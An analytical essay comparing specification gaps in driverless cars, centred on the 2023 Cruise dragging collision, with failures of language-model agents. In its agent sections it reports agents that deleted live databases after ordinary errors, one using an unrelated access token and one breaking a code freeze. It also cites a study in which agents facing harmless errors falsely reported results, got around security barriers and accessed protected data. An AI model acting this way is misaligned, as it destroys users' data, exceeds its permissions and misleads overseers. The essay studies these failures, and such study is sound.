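# What specification gaps in automated driving imply for general-purpose AI agents

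## Operating domains, specifications and language-model agents

A specification gap is a situation an automated system encounters for which its design provides no response, or a harmful one. Engineers who build automated vehicles have to plan for such gaps because a driverless car has nobody on board to improvise. They specify in advance the conditions in which the car may drive, design a stopped state for it to reach when something goes wrong, and change the software after an incident to prevent the same failure from recurring.

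Language-model agents now work on computers with comparable independence. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue a given text. A language-model agent is such a model working towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a command, and reading the results. Users bring it software bugs, spreadsheets and other work, which may include tasks that no developer anticipated. Whether the vehicle engineers' methods help with these agents depends on the assumptions behind those methods.

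### The operating domain

An operating domain is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system. The driving industry calls it the "operational design domain", or ODD, and usually cites *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a document from the engineering association SAE International that engineers mostly call J3016. It defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats the core of SAE's wording.

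California also requires a manufacturer seeking a permit for commercial driverless service to identify its vehicles' ODD and describe the common conditions in which they cannot operate. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles explained this requirement when it licensed the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo (California DMV, 2021). The table compares the two companies' ODDs. The limits for Cruise come from the state's utilities commission, the CPUC, which granted the company California's first deployment permit for a driverless passenger service, with the right to charge fares. Cruise's road type entry comes from the DMV. The limits for Waymo come from its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026).

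| | Cruise, first driverless deployment permit | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Selected streets in San Francisco | The area on Waymo's California map |
| Roads | Surface streets | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways |
| Speed | Up to 30 mph | All speed limits |
| Weather | No heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow | Everything except widespread snow or ice on the road |
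| Time of day | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | All hours |

Cruise's limits kept its cars to a small, quiet part of the world. Waymo's exclude little more than snowy or icy roads and unmapped places, though the company can tighten them for some hours, road features or weather. Most of what an early robotaxi could avoid is therefore now inside the domain, and the car has to cope with it. Neither column of the table lists any events. If a mattress falls off a van on a mapped road at noon in clear weather, the Waymo car behind it is within its domain on every line of the table, but the table doesn't specify what the car should do next.

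Somebody also has to notice when the operating conditions no longer hold. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that safety engineering has often left this to a human operator, such as a pilot who is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. In a driverless car, the job falls by default to the car, which may have to refuse a trip and needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly puts it outside its domain. Guidance from the University of York requires developers to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a human driver. This demand is reasonable where a car has some means of detecting the edge of its domain, such as a map boundary or a snow-covered road.

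*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly by SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls the safe state the "minimal risk condition". It defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the road, the car may stop in its lane, leave traffic before stopping, or return to its depot, though critics object that a stopped car can itself cause harm.

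### Specification gaps and performance failures

A specification, whether written down or built into the design, defines what a system must do in which situations. For example, a robotaxi's specification might include the rule that at a red light the car stops before the line and waits for green.

An automated car drives through a red light because low evening sun shines straight into its camera and the software classifies the light as green. This is a performance failure because the specification covered the situation and the car did not do what the specification required.

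An automated car has a rule for red and green traffic lights but none for dark ones, so when a power cut turns the lights off, it crosses the junction at full speed. This is a specification gap. A gap can also be a rule that exists but does harm. If an ambulance comes up behind the car at a red light, the car obeys its rule and holds the ambulance up until the light changes.

The two kinds of failure call for different repairs. A better camera, or more training on images with low sun, would help with the first. Neither would help at the dark junction, because nobody has decided what the car should do there. Engineers can disagree about which kind of failure they have found. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, tracked the front half, ignored the rear half although its sensors had detected it, and drove into the rear. One could equally call this a tracking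 error or a failure to specify how the car should treat a vehicle that bends in the middle.

Neither the dark junction nor the ambulance involves a broken part or a mistake in the code, so the older car safety standard, ISO 26262, does not cover them. It deals with hardware failures and systematic errors in hardware or software, and assumes that the intended function is safe. To address what this leaves out, ISO (2022) published a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Its central term is functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in what the designers specified or in what the system is technically able to do. Such a shortcoming leads to hazardous behaviour when a particular circumstance triggers it, even if the system has no faults. ISO considers the problem especially relevant to systems that use machine learning.

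ISO illustrates the technical kind with an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The system's recognition is not accurate enough for that sign in that place, although nothing in the car has broken. ISO calls the other kind an insufficiency of specification. Its example is an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the system cannot process it appropriately. ISO also uses the term "specification gaps" here, and notes that such an insufficiency can be known or unknown at any given point in the system's life. ISO's terms are close to the ones above but not identical. A performance insufficiency in ISO's sense is a lasting weakness, whereas a performance failure is an event and can be caused by an ordinary fault. For example, a car that runs a red light because its brakes have failed has also not done what its specification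 requires.

ISO 21448 thus drops the assumption that a car built as intended is safe. According to Koopman and Widen, the standard still rests on the assumption that developers can make the specification complete enough before they release the vehicle, although it calls for repeated rounds of testing to uncover unknown hazardous scenarios. That assumption is debatable for a robotaxi, but it is much harder to see what "complete enough" would mean for a system whose users make up its tasks.

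### How a language-model agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, holds its permissions and returns results. A tool is anything the harness can operate for the model, such as a command line, a web browser, a company's booking system or another agent. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which the model either calls a tool or answers in text at each step, and each tool's output affects later steps.

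Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why the website no longer shows prices, and to fix it.

1. The harness puts together a text that contains the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the owner's request, which is the goal. It sends this text to the model.
2. The model produces an output. Here the output is a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and what to do with it: open the website's error log.
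3. The harness recognises the tool call, checks it against the permissions and runs it.
4. The result comes back. According to the log, the website cannot reach the database that holds the prices. The harness adds this result to the text.
5. The model receives the longer text and produces its next output, and the cycle repeats until the model answers the owner without calling a tool, or until the harness or the owner ends the run.

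After the fourth step, the model could produce a command that restarts the database, changes the address in the website's settings, or restores last month's backup over this month's orders. It could also stop and ask the owner. The harness accepts all of these as well-formed outputs and will carry out whichever one it receives unless a permission blocks it.

The range of possibilities depends on the agent. Hong and colleagues distinguish domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools those tasks need, from general-purpose agents, which take on an open-ended set of tasks with broadly applicable tools. An airline's reservation assistant that can look up tickets and issue refunds, but cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code, is domain-specific. General-purpose agents include ChatGPT's agent mode, which can observe a screen and control the mouse and keyboard,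 and command-line agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, which edit files, run commands and use the internet. Users of general-purpose agents decide what to do with the tools the developer supplies.

### Where an agent's specification lies

The developer of an automated vehicle can at least try to keep the specification in one place, but a language-model agent's specification is split across four places, and different people write the parts at different times.

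The developer first trains the model with examples and ratings of good conduct until it tends to behave as desired. The resulting disposition is stored in a very large collection of numbers. Nobody can look up in them what the model will do when it cannot connect to a price database, so one has to test it. As Hong and colleagues put it, this kind of training makes unsafe actions less likely but cannot guarantee that they never happen.

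The developer's instructions are ordinary sentences that the harness places before the user's request, and they can be quite precise. In an airline test that Hong and colleagues examined, the instructions forbid the agent to help with a booking once the passenger has flown any part of the flight. The agent can still cancel a flight that has already taken place, because the model receives the rule only as text and the harness does not enforce it. In the terms used above, this is a performance failure, because the rule existed and covered the case.

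A user's request usually names a desired outcome and little else. For example, a shop owner who asks for prices to be put back on her website doesn't mention the backup or this month's orders, because she had no reason to think of them.

Rules in the harness apply to actions. A harness can hold every refund above 50 dollars until a manager approves it, regardless of the customer's story or its effect on the model's output. This makes such rules dependable, but blocking an action does not specify what the agent should do instead.

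None of the four contains a list of the situations the agent will meet, and it is hard to see who could write one. The people who train and instruct the model do not yet know the task. The user knows the task but has not seen the error log. The harness rules apply to actions, and the same delete command can be routine in one folder and disastrous in another. Waymo's engineers cannot list every event in advance either, but they know that each one will happen to a car on a road during a trip.

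Benchmarks (standardised tests) provide some indirect evidence that little gets written down about how agents should behave. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 61% gave no requirements for the agent's behaviour, relying instead on unstated common sense. Another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The few with checkable requirements all concerned domain-specific agents, whose tasks and tools are limited enough for someone to list the rules. The review covered only tests, and developers may well have fuller documents for the agents they sell.

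Vague goals can also make the distinction between specification gaps and performance failures useless. If "do nothing unsafe" counts as specifying what to do in every situation, then an agent never meets a gap, and all its failures are performance failures by definition. It is more useful to treat a situation as unspecified when the goal names neither a situation nor an action that someone could check, even if the developer meant the goal sincerely.

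How much of the experience with automated vehicles carries over to general-purpose agents then turns on three questions.

- Does the operating domain transfer? A robotaxi's fits into five lines of a table, and there are proposals to define operating domains for AI in general, but a general-purpose agent's users choose the conditions it works in.
- Does unspecified behaviour after an error recur? In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian, stopped, and then did further harm by pulling to the side of the road with the pedestrian underneath. An agent that has just read an error message also has to do something next.
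- Does fixing failures after incidents scale? A correction to a robotaxi's software benefits a whole fleet that goes on doing the same job, while the users of an agent keep bringing it new ones.

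## The Cruise collision of October 2023 and the car's response to it

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty driverless Cruise car in downtown San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The first impact was partly bad luck, but the car pulled forward as part of a collision response that Cruise's engineers had designed to improve safety.

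Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for and released together (Cruise, 2024): a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has merged their timelines. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that both documents present the most favourable picture for a company trying to regain its regulators' trust. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, and Cruise redacted large parts of the published analysis. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the company withheld even the number of cameras on the car. The timings rest on video and sensor recordings, and Koopman accepts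 the basic facts. The reasons behind the design are much less certain, because many of the redactions are in the passages on how the car responds to collisions.

### The sequence of events

The table gives times in seconds from the Cruise car's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk beyond the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car is moving at 5.5 mph. |
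| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the next one. The car has reached 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
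| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph. |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is still moving. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet from where it first stopped, with a rear tyre on her legs. |

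The car sped up the whole time the pedestrian was crossing its lane because its software predicted that she would be out of the way. Koopman notes that California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The software kept tracking her and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the predicted paths of those two were consistent with a collision. But the software compared their paths only with the Cruise car's own route and, Exponent found, did not consider that they might collide with each other. Cruise staff later called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies in a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), that a pedestrian being hit and thrown into another lane is quite foreseeable.

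Analysts disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the car hit her would have prevented contact. The car issued the command about half a second later than that and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it reached her. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on the half-second delay, though he allows that a real system needs some time to react.

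There is no such dispute about the second movement. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed some impact and not driven on without investigating.

### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes how the car responds to a collision. The software's collision detection subsystem detects the collision and selects what the car does next. In many cases the car pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stops and stays where it is, depending on the other road users involved, the place of impact and the perceived severity.

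According to Exponent's analysis, the subsystem sorts whatever the car has hit into one of two classes. The first contains motor vehicles and other large objects. The second contains "vulnerable road users" (people outside vehicles), small objects and anything the software cannot identify. The subsystem also estimates whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right, and ranks its severity by how likely an injury is. In this collision, the software registered a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one, so it selected an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre that takes the car to the edge of the road. If it had registered a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop.

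The mistake arose because the subsystem locates an impact using the positions that the tracking software gave nearby objects immediately before contact. The tracking depended on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In those last moments, the pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg remained in view, bent up and out towards the neighbouring lane, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

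A second error was in the car's map, which had the wrong label for the edge of the outermost lane. The car had first stopped in that lane, so it already met the location requirement for the manoeuvre it was about to begin, but the wrong label led the software to reject the spot as a stopping place. Cruise described the map error as a contributing factor in the movement, not a leading cause. Koopman responds that maps will always contain errors, and that a system that moves a car after a collision has to cope with them.

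The car dragged the pedestrian when it started moving again after the impact. Its software had lost its firm identification of the pedestrian shortly before the collision, but Exponent rejected this as the explanation for the dragging. The software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the lost identification did not change the car's response.

Exponent reported that Cruise introduced the post-collision pullover so that the car could reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Koopman suspects that public pressure also played a part, writing that Cruise "possibly" programmed the immediate pullover in response to months of complaints from city officials and residents about robotaxis blocking lanes and getting in the way of emergency crews. Cruise's recall report offers some support for this, since it gave the manoeuvre's purpose as limiting safety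 risks and "other disruption". Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on the design intent, but most of that passage is blank in the published version.

### Why the remote staff could not help

Cruise had people on duty who might have prevented the dragging. They worked in Arizona, several hundred miles away, and did not steer the cars or watch each one continuously. A car had to request their help. This one did so after the collision, but its software did not require it to wait for an answer before pulling over, and it stood still for only a twentieth of a second.

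Staff had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one staff member recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them to check these accounts, but Fortune (2024) also reports that the pullover had begun by the time the first three-second video reached the staff's screens.

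The help therefore came only about three seconds after the car's decision to move. Koopman concludes that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified regardless of the pressure to clear the road. His papers also raise a wider failing in Cruise's procedures, since neither investigation found any sign that the company called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the collision. When the emergency crew arrived, they had to ask the remote staff to keep the car still.

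The dragging ended because the pedestrian's body made the wheels turn at different speeds, and a monitor that watches for malfunctions detected the mismatch and stopped the car. Without the monitor, the pullover might have continued for up to 100 feet. The monitor had no more information about the pedestrian than the rest of the software. It worked because it could stop the car for moving abnormally, whatever the cause, without having to recognize her.

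### Whether the car was inside its operating domain

At 9:29 p.m., the car was outside the service hours in Cruise's first permit, which began at 10 p.m., but those limits had changed by October 2023. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* records that Cruise applied in December 2022 to expand its operating domain. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, described the proposed service as covering all of San Francisco, including the downtown core, 24 hours a day. The commission approved the expansion in August 2023. In a request for a rehearing, the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2023), and other city agencies objected that the approval set no limits on area or service hours.

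The other conditions were ordinary. The car was on a city street with a 25 mph limit and never exceeded 19.1 mph. It was dark, but there was street lighting, and Koopman found no mention of weather or anything else in the surroundings contributing to the collision. The commission's approval concerned paid rides and this car was empty, so the approval's terms don't fit this trip exactly, but nothing in the public record indicates that the car was outside its declared domain.

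The older limits would not have offered much protection either. They would have barred a paid ride on that street at 9:29, but the same collision could have happened an hour later with every condition met.

### Specification gap or performance failure

Cruise's account in the recall report fits a performance failure. The specification had a suitable response for a pedestrian struck by the front of the car, which was to stay put. The software mistook the impact for a side collision and selected the response meant for that, so the car pulled over. Exponent also identified the false side impact as the root cause of the movement. On this reading, the obvious repair is to locate impacts more accurately.

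One wrong label was enough to set the car in motion, despite plenty of evidence against moving. The software had tracked a pedestrian until moments before the impact and then lost her. A front wheel had gone over something, which set off the anti-lock brakes. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person. The request for human help was still unanswered.

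The collision points to a specification gap because no rule in the published account required the car to locate a pedestrian it had just lost track of before it moved. Koopman proposes that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the vehicle. He also objects to Cruise's existing rule that a car could move after a side impact. He considers this unwise after any injury unless a human driver or a very fast remote operator is involved. A person hit by the side of a car can also end up close to its wheels, so even a correct diagnosis of a side impact would not make pulling over safe in every case.

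Some Cruise staff initially thought the car had moved as designed. The morning after the collision, a team preparing to brief the regulator, NHTSA, drafted an answer saying that the company had not identified a fault in the car's response. Their notes describe a pullover as the "design response" to a minor collision. This view was preliminary, and the recall report later replaced it, but it shows how a car can carry out its instructions and still do something nobody wanted.

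Reading the dragging as a specification gap also has weaknesses. If the software had located the impact correctly, the car would have stayed put and the missing rule would not have mattered that night. Cruise may also have had such a rule that failed to work, which would again make the dragging a performance failure. Readers cannot check this because the tables in Exponent's section on the collision response are blacked out.

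Much of the disagreement comes from describing the situation in two ways. One description is that a pedestrian was under the front of the car, in which case the specification covered the situation but the software failed to recognise it. The other is that the car had probably hit a person whom the software had not located, in which case the specification called for a harmful response. The second description is more useful to a designer because software can act only on the information it has. A complete design therefore has to include what the car does when that information is missing or may be wrong.

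"Specification gap" is therefore a fair label for the dragging, as long as the misclassification that triggered it is also acknowledged. The car moved because of that error, and it had no rule that would have stopped it. Koopman's term, "functional insufficiency" from ISO 21448, covers both the error and the missing rule. He uses it because Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have caused the collision or the dragging.

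The label more easily fits an earlier moment, when the car was accurately tracking two other road users but its planning software had no provision for a collision between them. Better tracking would not have helped, because nobody had specified what the car should do with that information. Koopman suggests that if designers find it impractical to predict where a struck pedestrian will go, they can at least make the car slow down.

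### The fix

The day after the collision, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people very close by or underneath. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it. They cited the fleet's overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case". Koopman thinks Cruise should have paused, and that the cars may not have needed new sensors underneath, since a camera already had the pedestrian's legs in view.

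Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26, and in November it recalled the software on 950 vehicles (NHTSA recall 23E-086). The recall updated the collision detection subsystem, and Cruise said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was on October 2. That subsystem both diagnoses the collision and selects the response, so this description doesn't show whether the engineers improved the diagnosis, changed the rule for choosing a response, or did both. Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for a small fleet to confirm the repair by driving alone.

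The recall also dealt only with the car's behaviour after a collision. It did not address the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk or its failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit her. NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The agency closed the case in its *ODI Resume* (2025) because of the recall and because Cruise no longer had any automated cars on public roads.

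In their first meetings with regulators, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video that included the dragging, but they did not mention the dragging themselves, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging and suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24 (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

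### Five elements for comparison

Five features of the collision can be separated from cars and roads, which makes it possible to look for them in other automated systems.

1. **An unexpected event.** Something happens that the designers did not provide for, although it may have been foreseeable. Here it was a collision between two other road users that sent one of them into the car's lane.
2. **A wrong diagnosis.** The system settles on a definite but false account of what has happened. Cruise's software did not register "unknown impact". It registered a side impact.
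3. **A recovery action that is safe only if the diagnosis is right.** Pulling over is sensible after another car has scraped a door. With a person under the car, it is one of the worst things the car can do.
4. **Harm that cannot be undone.** A car that has wrongly stayed in its lane can move a minute later. Nobody can reverse the injuries from the dragging.
5. **Human help that comes too late.** People able to recognise the mistake are available, but the system acts before they can intervene.

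The third element connects the wrong diagnosis to the injury. If both kinds of impact had led to a full stop, the same error would have blocked a lane in San Francisco for a while. A blocked lane can also cause harm, particularly if an ambulance is stuck behind the car, and a designer has to weigh that against the harm from moving.

The elements can also appear without the full outcome. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty robotaxi belonging to another company, Zoox, and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying next to the vehicle at very low speeds. The incident involved an unexpected event and a car that moved when its software had lost track of someone nearby. It matches the third element only loosely,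 because Zoox described the car as resuming its travel, not as carrying out a special response to a collision. The fourth element was absent, and the rider's only injuries were minor ones from the fall.

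## Harmful recovery from ordinary errors in software agents

Software agents encounter errors routinely, unlike robotaxis, which rarely have collisions. An agent may find that a file is missing, a password has expired or a website refuses its request, and it has to respond somehow. In several public cases, the agent's response destroyed live data. Some of these cases resemble the Cruise sequence more closely than others. Experiments in which researchers planted harmless errors give a better idea of how readily agents respond to an error unsafely.

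### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the storage volume holding the company's live database on April 24, 2026. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He published it on X a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when he still did not know whether the data could be recovered. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token, a string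 of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single deletion command to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. Railway's systems ran the command without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

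Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account on the company's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agreed with Crane about the command, the token and the lack of any instruction to delete, but they differed on Railway's share of the blame. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway offered narrower tokens, but that this one had the broadest access possible, and Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the choice clear. Crane believed that the backups were gone, while Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

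Abdelwahab also explained that the deletion took effect at once because the agent used an older programming interface that had no delay. People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has since added a delay to the older interface.

Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware described the restoration as apparently complete, and TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reported that it took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in. Crane's company and Railway both had an interest in how the story was told, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product, but they agree on what the agent did.

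### The agent's later explanation

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. Its reply listed the rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this a confession, and news headlines repeated the word.

The model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model produced it like any other output, by continuing a text, which now included Crane's question and probably much of the run's log, with the rules and the command in it. A model can build a plausible story from such material whether or not the guess played any part in the deletion. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, advised readers to be cautious for a similar reason, because the chatbot had supplied some of the details itself.

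Some of the agent's reply can be checked. The command is on record, and Crane confirms that the rules match Cursor's documented instructions and those of his own project. But nobody can check whether the agent made the guess it gave as the reason for the deletion. Exponent could establish from the Cruise car's data that the software had registered a side impact, whereas Crane's post has no comparable record from the moments before the deletion. The guess fits the circumstances, since deleting a live database would not fix a login problem in a test environment. But a model whose output did not depend on which environment the volume belonged to could have issued the same command.

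Crane believes the agent violated every rule it had, which would make the deletion a performance failure. The wording of the rules doesn't quite support this. One rule prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume at a cloud provider is not a git command. An engineer would see that the rule's purpose covers both, but its text covers only git commands. The other quoted rule prohibited guessing without specifying a situation or action that anyone could check. Neither rule specified what to do about a credential that did not match, so "specification gap" is the better description.

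### Replit and a website on a new laptop

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds software from a user's instructions. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live system. The agent later attributed its commands to panic over database queries that had returned nothing. The word "panic" is only text the model produced, and the explanation is weak evidence of the same kind as the PocketOS reply.

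In the other case, engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on his new laptop led the automation to misidentify which systems were real and which were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course data, when it was supposed to remove duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support and wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent by letting it both make and execute the changes.

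The table compares the three cases with the five elements of the Cruise collision.

| Element | PocketOS | Replit | Grigorev's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected event | A credential did not match | Queries returned nothing, by the agent's later account | A setup mistake on a new laptop |
| Wrong diagnosis | The volume served only the test environment, by the agent's later account | None established | The live site was a set of duplicates |
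| Recovery action that is safe only if the diagnosis is right | Deleting the volume | Unclear what the commands were meant to repair | Deleting the duplicates, though this was part of the job |
| Harm that cannot be undone | Railway recovered the data, but not the lost working day | The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work, which doesn't show that the loss was permanent | Grigorev recovered the data |
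| Human help that comes too late | The agent asked nobody, and the deletion took nine seconds | The agent did not wait for the approval it needed | Grigorev noticed after the deletion had begun |

PocketOS is the closest match, although the evidence for its wrong diagnosis is the agent's own account. Replit is a poor match because a freeze is an explicit instruction to change nothing, even when a query returns no results. An agent that changes something during a freeze has broken that instruction, which is a performance failure. A more complete specification would not have helped Lemkin, because the instruction he needed was already in place.

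Grigorev's case has the clearest wrong diagnosis of the three, but the agent was clearing away what looked like duplicates, not responding to an error. A person who trusted the same faulty setup might have deleted the same things. The case shows that a routine job can depend on one false belief about which system is which, and the PocketOS deletion may have depended on one too.

A complaint on Railway's user forum, if accurate, matches the pattern more closely than the incidents involving Replit and Grigorev's website. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user johanstivenrengifo wrote that they had asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. They said the agent deleted the database and the disk that held the data, then set up an empty replacement. The user marked the thread as solved without any public reply, so there is little to confirm the account.

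People publish cases like these because the damage was spectacular. The cases show that harmful recovery from an ordinary error can happen, but not whether it is typical. Finding that out requires giving many agents the same error and recording what they do.

### An experiment with harmless errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell University (2026) gave agents simple tasks and arranged for something ordinary to go wrong. They were looking for an accidental meltdown, which they define as "unsafe or harmful behavior in response to a benign environmental error". The tests involved no attacker, no malicious user and no trick hidden in the files. Earlier tests had mostly measured whether agents still finish their tasks when something breaks, or whether an attacker can use an error message to mislead them.

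The agents worked in an isolated software environment that could fake errors, such as a missing file or an error page in place of a website. Each task also had a version without the error. Jha and colleagues used seven errors, five harnesses (including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code) and nine models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The three coding harnesses had full access to files and the command line. The team argues that many people run them this way.

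They first examined what agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 did after errors, then sorted the risky conduct into 13 behaviours in five groups:

- searching or reading well beyond what the task needs
- giving a false report of what happened
- contacting outsiders without permission
- weakening or getting around a security barrier
- obtaining or disclosing protected information

A language model then graded each run against this list and rated the severity of each behaviour as low, medium or high. Only behaviours rated medium or high counted towards a meltdown. The grader also recorded whether the agent had only planned each behaviour, attempted it or carried it out.

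Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The affected runs had two such behaviours on average. The rate varied widely with the error. The table shows this for the main experiment, which excludes a small pilot with Claude.

| Task | Error | Runs | Runs with a meltdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse an online file | The site refuses because of too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
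| Report a value from a file | The file needs administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| Summarise a local file | The file is missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| Summarise a local file | The agent lacks permission to read it | 180 | 80.0% |
| Analyse data at a web address | The page does not exist | 840 | 69.5% |
| Summarise a web page | Part of the requested content is missing | 180 | 14.4% |
| Run a script | A component it needs is missing | 180 | 10.6% |

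The missing web page accounts for over 40% of these runs, but the overall figure doesn't depend much on that. If all seven errors counted equally, the average would be about 62%.

The low rate for the script may be partly due to how the team worded the request. Every version asked whether a step had run, or asked for the output "or errors", so "it failed" was a complete answer. The requests for a value from a locked file left a gap, because they did not say what an agent should return if it could not read the file. Jha and colleagues did not set out to test whether this difference matters, though it would be easy to test. The two tasks also differ in other ways, since a missing component presents no security barrier to get around.

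### How much the error itself explains

Agents rarely behaved like this when there was no error. The team applied the same grading to 406 successful runs without errors and found one behaviour of medium severity, two of low severity and none of high severity. That is 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, against 66.8 per 1,000 in the runs with errors.

The difference is too large for the grader to be flagging everything, but part of it comes from the design of the comparison. An agent that opens its file at the first attempt has no reason to look elsewhere for it, so several of the 13 behaviours could hardly occur. The comparison does show that the agents were not misbehaving before anything went wrong.

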